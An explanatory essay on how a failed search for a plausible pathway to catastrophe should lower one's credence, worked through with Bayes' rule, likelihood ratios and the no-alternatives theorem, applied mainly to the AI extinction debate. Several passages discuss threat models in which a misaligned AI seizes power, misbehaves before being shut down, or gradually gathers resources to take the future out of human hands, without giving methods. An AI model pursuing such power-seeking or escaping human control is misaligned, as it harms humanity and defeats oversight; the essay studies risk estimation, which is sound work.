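# How much failing to find a plausible pathway to a catastrophe should lower one's credence in it

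## The question and the probability it needs

People who want to judge how likely a catastrophe is usually begin by looking for a series of events, each believable, that would lead from the present world to the disaster. Often they find none, and then have to decide how far to lower their estimate, if at all. Probability theory has a standard method for this, which works the same way for a pandemic, a reactor accident or a war. But much of the recent argument concerns artificial intelligence (AI).

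That argument reached a wide audience in September 2026, when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer on the warnings, asks, "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" Some people hear no convincing answer to this question and worry less as a result. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, reasoned this way in an interview with Jammot (2023), *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*. He said he was not much concerned about extinction, at least for the time being, "because the scenarios are not that concrete". In CNA's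 *How would AI kill all humans?*, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, went through five scenarios, described obstacles to most of them, and ended by saying he hoped people would not be too worried.

Others think the missing answer shows almost nothing. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* reported that Coxon conceded it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". He did not withdraw the warning. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the details don't matter, because a sufficiently capable AI would find methods that people cannot imagine. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* contrasts his view with those of several sceptics.

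Whether someone who has looked for a pathway to a catastrophe and found none should lower their estimate of its probability is a separate question from how much they should lower it. One can think the estimate should fall, but by too little to matter. Much of the public debate conflates the two questions.

### Credence, priors and odds

Hubinger's 10% is a credence, the probability that a person gives to a claim. It is not a measured frequency, because nobody has a record of earlier worlds with advanced AI in which to count extinctions. A credence expresses a person's confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates differences in confidence with a philosopher who strongly believes that she is alive, is fairly sure that she will live until her next conference talk, and is less sure that the talk will go well.

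Bets give credences a rough meaning. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in a claim should be willing to pay $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. The meaning is only rough because a person who hates gambling may refuse a good bet, and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. Bets also show why a person's credences must be consistent with each other. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its opposite. They would pay $75 for a ticket on the first and $30 for a ticket on the second. Exactly one of the tickets will pay $100, so they lose $5 whatever happens. To avoid sure losses like this, the two credences must add up to 1.

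People in the AI industry call their credence in an AI catastrophe "p(doom)", but they don't all mean the same event. Some mean literal extinction, others the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. The figures are also very rough. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist, has given 10% to 20%, and he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". The rules for changing a credence when new information arrives still apply to a guess as much as to a careful estimate.

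A prior is the credence someone holds before seeing new evidence. Philosophers disagree about how to choose one. Subjective Bayesians allow any prior that is internally consistent, while objective Bayesians also require it to be unbiased, which roughly means spreading credence evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to. Neither school has a method that would bring Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist who has put p(doom) at 99.99%, into agreement with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

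The arithmetic of changing a credence is easiest with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and Simon Fraser University's *Bayes' theorem* gives the conversion in both directions:

odds = probability ÷ (1 − probability)

probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

A credence of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. A credence of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, because 0.8 divided by 0.2 is 4. A credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, since for each chance in favour there are nine against.

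### Bayes' rule

The rule for revising a credence takes its name from Thomas Bayes, whose 1763 paper contains some of its core ideas. In the form that University of Dundee's *3.11 Bayes’ rule* sets out, it needs one multiplication:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting a piece of evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. In everyday English "likelihood" means probability, but statisticians use it for the degree to which a hypothesis predicts the data, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* explains. A ratio above 1 raises the credence in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged.

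*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of a medical test used on a group with one sick patient for every four healthy ones. The prior odds that a given patient is sick are 1 to 4, a credence of 20%. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 90 to 30, or 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives new odds of 3 to 4, which raises the credence that the patient is sick to about 43%.

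A negative result has its own likelihood ratio, separate from that of a positive result. Harvard's *Bayes Theorem with Odds and LR's*, a lesson for students that uses suspected Lyme disease as its example, therefore keeps the two apart. In Yudkowsky's example, 10% of sick patients and 70% of healthy ones test negative, a ratio of 1 to 7. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by one seventh gives 1 to 28, a credence of a little over 3%. A negative test is the closest medical analogy to a search that finds nothing. How much it should reassure anyone depends on how often sick patients test negative and how often healthy ones do.

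A simple example shows why we multiply. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, describe a person looking for a letter. There is an 80% chance that an assistant put it in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely, and a 20% chance that it is somewhere else. This is equivalent to ten equally likely places, eight in the desk and two outside it. The person opens four drawers and finds nothing. That leaves four places in the desk and two outside it, so the odds that the letter is in the desk are now 2 to 1, or about 67%.

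Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The prior odds that the letter is in the desk are 4 to 1. The chance of finding the first four drawers empty is one half if the letter is in the desk and 1 if it is elsewhere, so the likelihood ratio is one half and the odds fall to 2 to 1. The credence would be 78% after one empty drawer and 33% after seven.

Few people get these numbers right unaided. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students problems of this kind, about the desk or about a late bus that may have stopped running. In 35 cases the students' estimates correctly fell as the search or the wait went on. Another 19 students left the chance unchanged, and nobody gave a full set of correct figures. One participant insisted that the probability was 80%, "and that's it!", as if it were a fixed property of the desk. Others took off ten percentage points for every empty drawer, which leaves only 10% after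 seven drawers, when the right figure is 33%. Drawing the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, helped 18 of 54 new participants find the right figures for it, but none of them could do the same for the bus.

### Looking for keys in two places

The desk problem assumes that anyone who opens the right drawer will see the letter. Most searches are less reliable. The following example of a lost set of keys shows the difference, using invented but plausible numbers.

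Suppose someone thinks their keys are equally likely to be in a small, tidy drawer or at the office, and nowhere else. A careful search of the drawer would find the keys 98% of the time if they were there. The person searches carefully and doesn't find them. The probability of this result is 0.02 if the keys are in the drawer and 1 if they are at the office, so the likelihood ratio is 0.02. The prior odds of 1 to 1 become 1 to 50, and the person's credence that the keys are in the drawer falls from 50% to about 2%.

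On a different evening, the person again has a credence of 50%, this time that the keys are somewhere in the house, and the only alternative is the office. The house is large and cluttered, and they have five minutes to search. If the keys are in the house, a search like that would find them perhaps one time in five. They don't find the keys. The probability of this result is 0.8 if the keys are in the house and 1 if they are at the office, so the likelihood ratio is 0.8. The odds that the keys are in the house become 4 to 5, and the credence falls from 50% to about 44%.

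The detection rate is the probability that a search finds the thing if it is there. The miss rate is 1 minus the detection rate. In both searches the person started at 50% and found nothing; only the miss rate differed. The table adds a second starting point, for someone who thought before searching that the keys were probably at the office.

| | Tidy drawer | Cluttered house |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 98% | 20% |
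| Miss rate | 2% | 80% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Credence after the search, from a prior of 50% | 2% | 44% |
| Credence after the search, from a prior of 10% | 0.2% | 8.2% |

The fall in percentage points depends on the prior. For the cluttered house, it is nearly six points if the prior is 50% and less than two if it is 10%. The odds fall by the same factor in both rows. Two people who will never agree on a prior can therefore still agree on how good the search was, and so on the factor by which each should lower their odds. This helps considerably in the AI dispute, where the priors are far apart.

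Failing to find a pathway settles little without an estimate of the miss rate, the probability that the search would find nothing even if a pathway existed. As Read the Sequences' *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* explains, a missing observation can be strong or very weak evidence, depending on how likely the cause was to produce it.

### From keys to catastrophes

In the case of a catastrophe, the search is for a pathway, meaning a sequence of events that would lead from the present to the catastrophe. A failed search is a limited effort that finds no plausible pathway. It could be an evening of hard thinking by one sceptic or a year of work by a panel of specialists. The detection rate is the probability that the search finds a real pathway, given that one exists, and the miss rate is again one minus the detection rate. The evening and the year probably have different detection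 rates, yet people often report either failure in the same words, "nobody can say how it would happen".

Searches for a pathway sometimes succeed, at least in the searcher's opinion. In The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a columnist who had lived through several predictions of doom asked an AI system how AI could plausibly cause human extinction. The reply contained what the columnist called "a few scarily plausible ideas", and the columnist's doubts began to weaken.

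The likelihood ratio for a failed search is the probability that the search fails if the catastrophe will happen, divided by the probability that it fails if the catastrophe will not happen. With the keys, the second probability was 1, because a person cannot find keys in a house that does not contain them. With a catastrophe, a searcher might find a real pathway that events never follow, much as a dry forest can go a whole summer without a fire. A searcher might also accept a pathway that would not work. Either possibility brings the second probability below 1, so the likelihood ratio no longer equals the miss rate.

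To estimate how much a failed search should lower one's credence, one first has to define what would count as finding a pathway. One then has to estimate how often such a search misses real pathways, allowing for any agent that could find pathways the searcher cannot. These judgements give the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds, which can be converted into the new credence.

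## Whether a failed search is evidence at all

If finding a plausible pathway to a catastrophe would have raised someone's credence in that catastrophe, then looking for one and not finding it must lower their credence, though perhaps only by a tiny amount. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which people often use to dismiss such failed searches, is therefore false if taken literally.

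### The prior is an average

A person's credence before the search already allows for both ways the search could end. If the catastrophe happens, it happens either after a find or after a failure, so:

P(catastrophe) = P(find) × P(catastrophe, given a find) + P(no find) × P(catastrophe, given no find)

The prior is an average of the credences the person would hold after a find and after a failure, weighted by the probabilities of those outcomes, which add up to 1. An average of two different numbers lies between them, so if a find would raise the credence above the prior, a failure must lower it. Read the Sequences rejects the slogan on these grounds.

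Suppose someone has a credence of 10% in a catastrophe, thinks there is a 25% chance that they will find a plausible pathway to it, and would raise their credence to 19% if they did. The cases in which they find one contribute 25% of 19%, or 4.75 percentage points, to the original 10%. The other 5.25 points must come from the 75% of cases in which they find nothing, so their credence in those cases has to be 7%. Finding a pathway would raise their credence by nine points and failing to find one would lower it by three, because failure is three times as likely. If they had thought there was only a 1% chance of finding one, and a find would still raise their credence by nine points, failure would lower it by less than a tenth of a point. People who never expected to find a pathway should hardly lower their credence when they don't.

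The proof depends on some conditions, which Stephens (2011) illustrates with a cabin in the snow in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*. Someone who sees no bear tracks outside has some evidence that no bear has visited, provided they were uncertain to begin with and tracks are more likely after a visit than without one. They must also take into account everything else they know. If they share the cabin with a friend who always covers up bear tracks, they would see clean snow either way, so the lack of tracks is not evidence. A search of published research for ways to start a pandemic has the same weakness if specialists keep the dangerous details to themselves.

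The person also has to look. Someone who stays in bed will see no tracks whether or not a bear came. Likewise, a person who has neither tried to think of a pathway nor read anyone else's attempt has no failed search to reason from. They can't count "I haven't heard of one" as evidence unless they would probably have heard of one if it existed.

For a different reason, the proof may not apply to Nate Soares, who thinks the details of an AI catastrophe don't matter. If finding a specific pathway would not raise his credence, he can consistently leave it unchanged when a search fails. But he could not consistently raise it after a successful search and leave it unchanged after a failed one.

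### When every result confirms the fear

In February 1942 Earl Warren, a California politician, testified at a congressional hearing in San Francisco about the supposed danger from Japanese Americans. When a questioner pointed out that they had committed no sabotage so far, Warren replied that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He believed that a fifth column of secret enemy supporters was waiting to strike at a chosen moment, as Japan had at Pearl Harbor. The United States later interned Japanese Americans.

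As Read the Sequences points out, a fifth column might well delay its sabotage, but an absence of sabotage is even more likely if there is no fifth column. The absence was therefore evidence against a fifth column, though not proof. The averaging argument also shows Warren's mistake. He would surely have taken an act of sabotage as evidence of a fifth column, so he could not also take the lack of sabotage as evidence of one, because both of his possible later credences would then have been higher than the one he started with.

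Warren's argument may have sounded reasonable because it is close to a true observation. He noticed that months without sabotage favoured patient saboteurs over impatient ones, but he wrongly concluded that they also made it more likely that there were any saboteurs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts with a credence of 10% in a fifth column that would strike at once, 10% in one that would wait, and 80% in none at all. Months without sabotage rule out the impatient group. Credence in a patient fifth column then rises from 10% to 11%, but credence in a fifth column of either kind falls from 20% to 11%.

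Both sides of the AI debate can make this mistake. A worried person makes it by treating a convincing pathway as proof of danger and a missing one as proof that the danger is too subtle to see. A failed search is less surprising if the AI is much cleverer than the searcher, so credence should fall less, but it should still fall. A sceptic makes the mistake if they would have dismissed any pathway as science fiction and still feel reassured when nobody offers one. Both can guard against it by writing down, before the search, what they would conclude if it succeeded.

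### Why a find can be strong evidence and a failure weak

Scientists have long used the slogan, which is odd if it is false. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces it to an argument among British geologists in the 1890s about foreign boulders scattered over England. Most thought that glaciers had carried the boulders. Henry Howorth proposed that Danish pirates had used some of the boulders as anchors, and asked where the terminal moraine was, the heap of debris that a glacier leaves at its front edge. Thomas Sheppard replied in 1895 that someone had already identified a possible moraine. He added that a missing moraine would not rule out a glacier, and credited the slogan to another geologist, Dugald Bell.

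Two years later Bell himself argued from missing evidence. Some geologists thought that the sea had once covered the land and that melting ice had floated the boulders in. Bell answered that a sea that high would have left traces all over the country, and there were hardly any. This was consistent of him, because a sea over much of Britain would almost certainly leave marks, while a single glacier might easily not leave a moraine that anyone would find.

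The philosopher of science Elliott Sober gave a general account of this difference in 2009. His main example is an expedition that looks for fossils of a form intermediate between two living species, to test whether the two share an ancestor. *Objective Evidence and Absence* (Strevens 2008), a commentary on Sober's paper, explains the reasoning. If the species share an ancestor, intermediate forms must have existed. If they don't, an intermediate form is less likely to have existed, though it could have, because one species may once have looked more like the other. Finding a fossil intermediate is therefore evidence for a shared ancestor, and failing to find one is evidence against it.

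The two pieces of evidence can differ greatly in strength. Suppose an intermediate form certainly existed if the species share an ancestor, and had a 10% chance of existing if they don't. The table compares two digs, one with a 1% chance of finding a fossil of the form if it existed, and one with a 90% chance. The numbers are all invented.

| | Poor dig (1%) | Thorough dig (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio for a shared ancestor after a find | 10 | 10 |
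| Likelihood ratio for a shared ancestor after a failure | 0.99 | 0.11 |

A find multiplies the odds by 10 whichever dig produced it, because the quality of the dig affects the top and bottom of the ratio equally and cancels out. It doesn't cancel out after a failure, so the poor dig leaves the odds almost unchanged, while the thorough one cuts them to about a ninth. According to Brewer, Sober thought the slogan survives because people see no harm in treating a very small difference as no difference.

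The same is roughly true of pathways. A searcher's hurry is no reason to discount a real pathway they find, but it is the main thing to know if they find nothing. However, careless searchers are probably also more likely to accept a pathway that would not work, a mistake the fossil example leaves out.

### Agreeing on the direction but not the amount

Strevens thinks Sober was too quick to call the slogan false. He takes it to mean that absence of evidence is not objective evidence of absence. Evidence is objective to the extent that scientists can agree on the probabilities that determine its strength.

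He illustrates this with a simpler question, whether a particular intermediate form ever existed. If it did not, the probability of finding its fossil is zero, so everyone agrees that a find settles the matter, whatever they think of the dig. If the expedition finds nothing, scientists have to estimate how likely it was to miss the fossil of a form that did exist. That depends on where the animals lived, what ate them, how often their bones turned to stone and whether anyone dug in the right place, and scientists will give very different answers. They agree that the failure is evidence against the form's existence, but they can't tell whether it probably never existed or they "have not looked nearly hard enough".

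This describes the AI dispute rather well. Marcus and Soares could agree that a failed search should lower one's credence in extinction and still disagree widely about the miss rate.

But anyone who ignores failed searches because only objective evidence counts must also accept that no amount of fruitless searching counts against the existence of anything, unless the searchers have covered every possible place. Strevens admits that this is "a rather extreme doctrine", and says he aims to interpret the slogan, not defend it. Scientists may have reasons to set a high standard for what they officially accept, but a person deciding how worried to be still needs a number and has to use the available evidence. Disagreement about the miss rate is a reason to estimate it more carefully and to state a range. Leaving the credence unchanged amounts to assuming that the search was certain to fail even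 if a pathway existed, which is also a judgement about the miss rate, and usually a less plausible one.

### Evidence that nobody expected to find

Sober and others hold what Brewer calls the Probabilistic View, that missing evidence counts strongly against a hypothesis only if people had good reason to expect to find it. Brewer objects that this view undervalues arguments from missing evidence in the study of the distant past, where so much has disappeared that scientists can rarely expect to find anything.

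Brewer's case is the beginning of plate tectonics, the movement of the large plates that make up the Earth's surface. Geologists have proposed dates from about 4 billion to less than 1 billion years ago. Some rocks seem to form only where plates move, such as blueschist, which forms when one plate slides beneath another, and ophiolites, pieces of ocean floor that moving plates have pushed onto land. Apart from a few older ophiolites, the rocks of this kind that geologists have found date from the Neoproterozoic, which began about 1 billion years ago, or later. The geologist Robert Stern concludes that the present episode of plate tectonics began in the Neoproterozoic. Others reply that older examples formed but eroded, or that a hotter Earth recycled its crust faster and destroyed them.

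On Brewer's own Pragmatic View, geologists should treat the missing rocks as evidence even when they had little hope of finding any, because doing so gives them something to investigate. Anyone who thinks the plates moved earlier then has to explain where the rocks went, and geologists can test that explanation.

This is a good reason to take a failed search seriously as a starting point for research, but a weaker reason to lower a credence. Brewer argues that credences are dispositions to act as if something were true, so acting as if the missing rocks count as evidence is close to believing that they do. But a geologist can work from a hypothesis for a year without being willing to bet on it at the odds a high credence would imply.

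Stern's own arguments also fit the Probabilistic View better than Brewer's conclusion suggests. Stern tries to show that the rocks would have survived. Erosion affects different kinds of rock differently, so heavy erosion should have made their frequencies vary differently over time, yet they rise and fall together. Stern also points to other evidence of plate movement that survives from about 1.8 to 2 billion years ago. He reasons that if traces from before and after the quiet period have lasted, traces from the quiet period should have lasted too. Brewer notes possible gaps in both arguments, such as the possibility that a catastrophe destroyed all the traces from one period. If Stern's arguments succeed, the missing rocks are strong evidence because geologists should have expected to find them.

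People who search for pathways can use the same procedure. After a failed search, they can list the ways they could have missed a real pathway, such as having too little time, lacking an expert in the relevant field or imagining only familiar weapons, and then check each one. Each explanation they rule out makes the failure stronger evidence against a pathway.

### Failing to find alternatives to a theory

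Someone searching for pathways usually doesn't know how many exist. Philosophers of physics have studied a similar problem. Experiments cannot yet test the predictions of string theory, a proposed account of the basic constituents of matter, but some physicists trust it partly because nobody has found a good alternative. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) proved in *The No Alternatives Argument* that failing to find an alternative can be a legitimate reason for more confidence in a theory.

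Dawid and colleagues argue that a failed search for alternatives to a theory is evidence about how many alternatives exist, including ones nobody has thought of. If scientists search hard and find none, there are probably fewer than one might have feared. That makes the existing theory more likely to be right, in the sense that it agrees with all past and future observations.

The theorem makes five assumptions:

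- Once the number of alternatives is known, the failure to find one says nothing more about the theory.
- The number of alternatives is independent of how hard the problem is for the scientists.
- More alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and a harder problem never makes it less likely.
- More alternatives never make the theory more likely to be right.
- There is real uncertainty about the number, and for at least two of the possible numbers the difference matters both to the search and to the theory.

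Write yₖ for the probability that there are exactly k alternatives, tₖ for the probability that the theory is right if there are k, and fₖ for the probability that the search fails if there are k. Averaged over the possible levels of difficulty, the central step of the proof is:

P(right and search fails) − P(right) × P(search fails) = the sum, over every pair i < k, of yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢ − fₖ)

The failure supports the theory exactly when the left side is positive. Each term on the right compares a smaller number of alternatives, i, with a larger one, k. With fewer alternatives, the theory is at least as likely to be right and the search is at least as likely to fail, so neither bracket is negative. The last assumption makes at least one term positive, so the sum is positive. Dawid and colleagues extend the result to people who think there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as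 they aren't certain of it.

For a catastrophe, k is the number of real pathways. More pathways make the catastrophe more likely and a failed search less likely, so the brackets now have opposite signs and the failure lowers credence. This agrees with the averaging argument, and it also shows that the failure lowers credence in the catastrophe by lowering the person's estimate of how many pathways exist.

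The second assumption is doubtful here, because a more capable adversary may both have more pathways and choose ones that are harder to find. *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) proves a more general version of the theorem that doesn't need this independence, but it still requires some link between the number of pathways and the chance that the search fails. If extra pathways were so much harder to find that they made failure more likely overall, a failed search would suggest that there are more pathways.

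#### Critics of the theorem

Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, argues that the theorem assumes what it should prove. Someone who thinks that only observations can support a theory has no reason to accept that a theory's probability depends on how many rivals it has. Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample with ten equally likely hypotheses, five of which imply a background claim. Ruling out one of those five makes the background claim less likely, and he argues that this should reduce the credence in the other four. But the background claim became less likely only because one of the five hypotheses that imply it was ruled out, so lowering the credence in the other four counts the same evidence twice. If the evidence is counted once, each of the nine remaining hypotheses rises from 10% to about 11%.

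His more general objection has little force against a search for pathways, though it may well trouble a physicist. A catastrophe needs at least one pathway, so the number of pathways matters by definition, unlike the number of rival theories.

A more serious problem is that the support may be negligible. *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (Menon 2018) makes this criticism, which Dawid and colleagues had partly anticipated. A failed search may mainly show that the problem is too hard for the scientists. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a theory is equally likely to have few alternatives or many, and that its chance of being right is 80% if there are few and 20% if there are many. If the search would fail 90% of the time with few alternatives and 30% with many, a failure raises the credence in the theory from 50% to 65%. If the problem is so hard that those figures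 are 95% and 90%, the theorem still applies, but a failure raises the credence to only 51%.

Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that scientists in a successful research field can plausibly hold the priors that make the support significant. The earlier paper suggested justifying these priors by the field's track record. If similar theories in the field have repeatedly made correct predictions, there were probably few alternatives to those theories, and so perhaps few to the new one. This reply helps physicists more than it helps people who forecast unprecedented catastrophes. Forecasters of extinction by AI, for example, have no past cases in which to compare the pathways that existed with those people had listed beforehand.

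### Having no reason to believe

Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, apply the same mathematics to arguments, where the unknown number is how many good arguments exist for a claim. If more good arguments would make the claim more likely, and would make a person more likely to have come across one, then not having come across one lowers the claim's probability. Their example is the philosopher Norwood Hanson, who treated having seen no good argument for God's existence as a good argument against it.

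This reasoning also works in reverse. Someone who has found no good argument against God's existence could use it to become more confident that God exists. Eva and Hartmann accept that this greatly limits the method, because a person who counts only the missing arguments on one side has ignored part of the evidence. They defend one-sided use only in special cases, such as when the person has no view about possible arguments on the other side, or when no such arguments exist. Hanson thought existence claims were of this last kind, since nobody offers a separate proof that green goblins don't exist. Menon entirely rejects the analogy with the no-alternatives theorem.

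People have searched on both sides of the debate about advanced AI, so it is not such a special case. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that he, Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic because they have spent many years looking for ways to make AI safe and "coming up empty-handed". Their argument has the same form as that of the sceptics, who have found no plausible pathway to disaster. Each failure is some evidence, so anyone who lowers their credence in a catastrophe because of the sceptics' failure must also raise it because of the pessimists' failure to find a reliable pathway to safety.

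### An unconvincing argument is a different result

Harms was replying to a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The reviewer, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6% and thought the book had not justified its extreme pessimism. Harms objected to criticising an idea because the evidence for it is inconclusive, saying "that's a problem with your body of evidence, not the ideas themselves".

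By the averaging argument, this is too strong. If a convincing book would have raised a reader's credence, an unconvincing one must lower it a little. Some of Harms's readers similarly argued that the leading advocates of a view would surely put their best arguments in a book about it. Harms accepted that weak arguments count against a claim if strong ones should be available when the claim is true, but he did not think this was such a claim. The book is also a short introduction for the general public, and such a book could easily fail to convince a careful reader even if its thesis were true.

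People confuse failing to find a pathway to a catastrophe with being unconvinced by someone else's argument for one. A searcher looks for any pathway, while a reader checks only those the author chose to describe. The reader's conclusion also depends on how well the author writes and how much proof the reader demands. Toby Walsh found obstacles to most of the five scenarios he examined, but that is little evidence against a sixth he didn't consider.

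An unconvincing argument is therefore usually weaker evidence than a failed search by a competent person. It becomes stronger evidence if many capable people, working separately and with good reasons to succeed, have tried to make the case and failed, because their combined attempts are something like a search. A reader who rejects the book and then spends an evening trying to think of pathways has two results, but they may overlap. If the reader spends most of the evening on the book's own scenarios, they have tested the same few pathways twice and should not lower their credence again as if they had searched new ones.

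## Deciding what would count as finding a pathway

Two people who look for a route to an AI catastrophe and find nothing may have been looking for different things. One may have wanted a complete plan for killing everybody by 2035, while the other wanted any believable story in which people lose control of their own affairs this century. Their failures bear on different claims, and their searches have different miss rates. It is best to decide what would count as a find before starting, because someone who decides afterwards can always set the standard just above their best idea.

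### The event and the date

The AI debate mixes at least three events: human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, and a disaster that kills a great many people but leaves the survivors in charge. For example, Bentham's Bulldog called 2.6% his credence in extinction from misalignment, which means AI pursuing goals that its makers did not intend. But the stages behind that number, which Harms restated with his agreement, cover any outcome in which humans all die or lose nearly all their power. Someone who looks only for ways AI could kill everyone has therefore tested only part of what the 2.6% covers. Bentham's Bulldog gives a separate 8% to disasters in which people misuse an AI that obeys them, so his credence in an AI catastrophe of either kind must be around 10%.

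Failing to find a pathway to one event may be only weak evidence against another. Suppose someone has a credence of 10% in a disaster that kills at least a billion people, including 1% for extinction. They look for a pathway to extinction and fail, and they think this failure was half as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't. Their credence in extinction falls to about 0.5%, but their credence in the wider disaster falls only to about 9.5%, because most of it was in disasters short of extinction.

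Failing to find a pathway to the wider event, a billion deaths, is more informative about the narrower one, extinction. Every route to extinction involves at least a billion deaths, so a good search for ways to kill a billion people should also find some routes to extinction. Loss of control isn't nested with the other two events in this way, because an AI could take control without killing anyone, and a pandemic could kill a billion people without any AI gaining power.

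The time period matters as much. Harms had to ask Bentham's Bulldog what period his first stage covered, and he said it was any time until the very distant future. Hubinger's figure of over 10% was for the next ten years. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agrees with the researcher Joe Carlsmith that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 is at least 5%, but thinks 5% is much too low. Comparing these numbers requires converting them to the same period. A search that considers only machines people can build today is a fair test for the next few years but a poor one for the period up to 2070.

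### Existence, use and discovery

Whether a pathway to a catastrophe exists is a separate question from whether someone or something will follow it, and from whether a given search will find it. For example, an unlocked window gives a burglar a way into a house, but most houses with an unlocked window go years without a burglary, and an owner who walks round at dusk may miss the window.

Bentham's Bulldog uses five stages that help to separate the first two claims. Each row of the table lists a way humanity might escape and the probability he assigns to it if the ways above it have failed.

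| Way of escaping | Chance |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power | 10% |
| Ordinary training makes it safe | 70% |
| Better safety methods make it safe | 70% |
| People see it misbehave and shut it down in time | 60% |
| The AI is not capable of defeating humanity | 20% |

Multiplying the chances that each escape fails (90%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80%) gives 2.6%. Only the last row is about whether an AI that wanted to defeat humanity would have a way to. The rest are mostly about whether any AI will be in a position to try. He is optimistic even though he thinks such an AI would probably succeed.

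People who ask "how would it kill us, exactly?" are usually asking about the last row. Suppose Bentham's Bulldog looked for a method, found none, and halved his 80% to 40%. His total would fall from 2.6% to 1.3%, and the first four rows would not change. Someone who doubts that AI will ever have hostile goals would need to search instead for ways such goals could arise.

Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, considers only the last row. It assumes that someone has built a very capable AI with the goal of making Earth uninhabitable and that safety research has failed, then asks what the AI could do. A convincing answer would show that a pathway exists given those assumptions, but the essay makes no claim about how likely they are. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, divides the argument in a similar way. The first two parts are that advanced AI systems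 will probably have goals and that those goals will probably be bad. The third is that such systems could take the future out of human hands, either by destroying humanity quickly or by gradually gathering power and resources.

A searcher who drops an idea because "nobody would do that" has judged how likely people are to follow the pathway, which may still exist. The searcher should record it as found but unlikely to be followed. Someone who searches for an evening, finds nothing and says "there is no way it could happen" has treated their failure to find a pathway as proof that none exists.

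### How high to set the bar

The searcher also has to decide how plausible a pathway must be to count. This standard affects the detection rate, because finding a real pathway means both thinking of it and accepting it. Someone who would think of a real pathway half the time, but would then reject it four times out of five, has a detection rate of 10%.

The strictest common standard requires a complete plan that uses only present technology. This rules out fantasies, but also most of what could happen over several decades. The loosest standard counts any story that nobody can immediately disprove. This includes pathways that would not work, and counting them also makes a failed search harder to interpret.

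A searcher can choose between standards by testing them on a catastrophe that has already happened. The searcher writes the account a careful person could have given using only what was known ten years earlier, then checks whether it meets each standard.

In August 1935, ten years before an American aircraft destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb, a careful person could have written that atomic nuclei hold far more energy than any chemical explosive, and that neutrons can enter nuclei. They could have added that if some element released two neutrons for every one it absorbed, the reaction would multiply and release energy on a huge scale. Leo Szilard had thought of such a chain reaction in 1933. But nobody yet knew of a suitable element, and scientists did not discover that uranium atoms split until the end of 1938. Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time, had already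 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Anyone who accepted only pathways that used existing technology would have rejected the account.

A lower standard that accepted any weapon based on new physics would have accepted the bomb, but it would also have accepted the "death ray". Early in 1935 the British Air Ministry asked the radio scientist Robert Watson-Watt whether such a ray, made of radio waves, could disable aircraft or their crews. His assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that it would need far more power than anyone could supply.

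The attacks of 11 September 2001 raise a separate issue, which is how people might use technology that already exists. In 1991 the airliners, the buildings and the flight schools all existed, so an account of hijackers flying airliners into buildings would have passed even the strict test of technology. A reader might still have wrongly rejected it because most hijackers wanted to bargain and survive.

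| Standard | Atomic bomb (1935) | Death ray (1935) | Airliner attacks (1991) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete plan with present technology | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| No step conflicts with known science or a rough calculation, and the account names every gap | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Nobody can disprove it on the spot | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

The middle standard does best here, but hindsight makes the test easier. Whoever writes the 1935 account knows which gap the physicists later filled. A fairer test would give a judge who doesn't know the outcomes a set of old accounts of possible disasters, only some of which happened. The time between the account and the event should also match the forecast's horizon. An account from ten years before the event is too easy a test for a forecast about a catastrophe by 2070.

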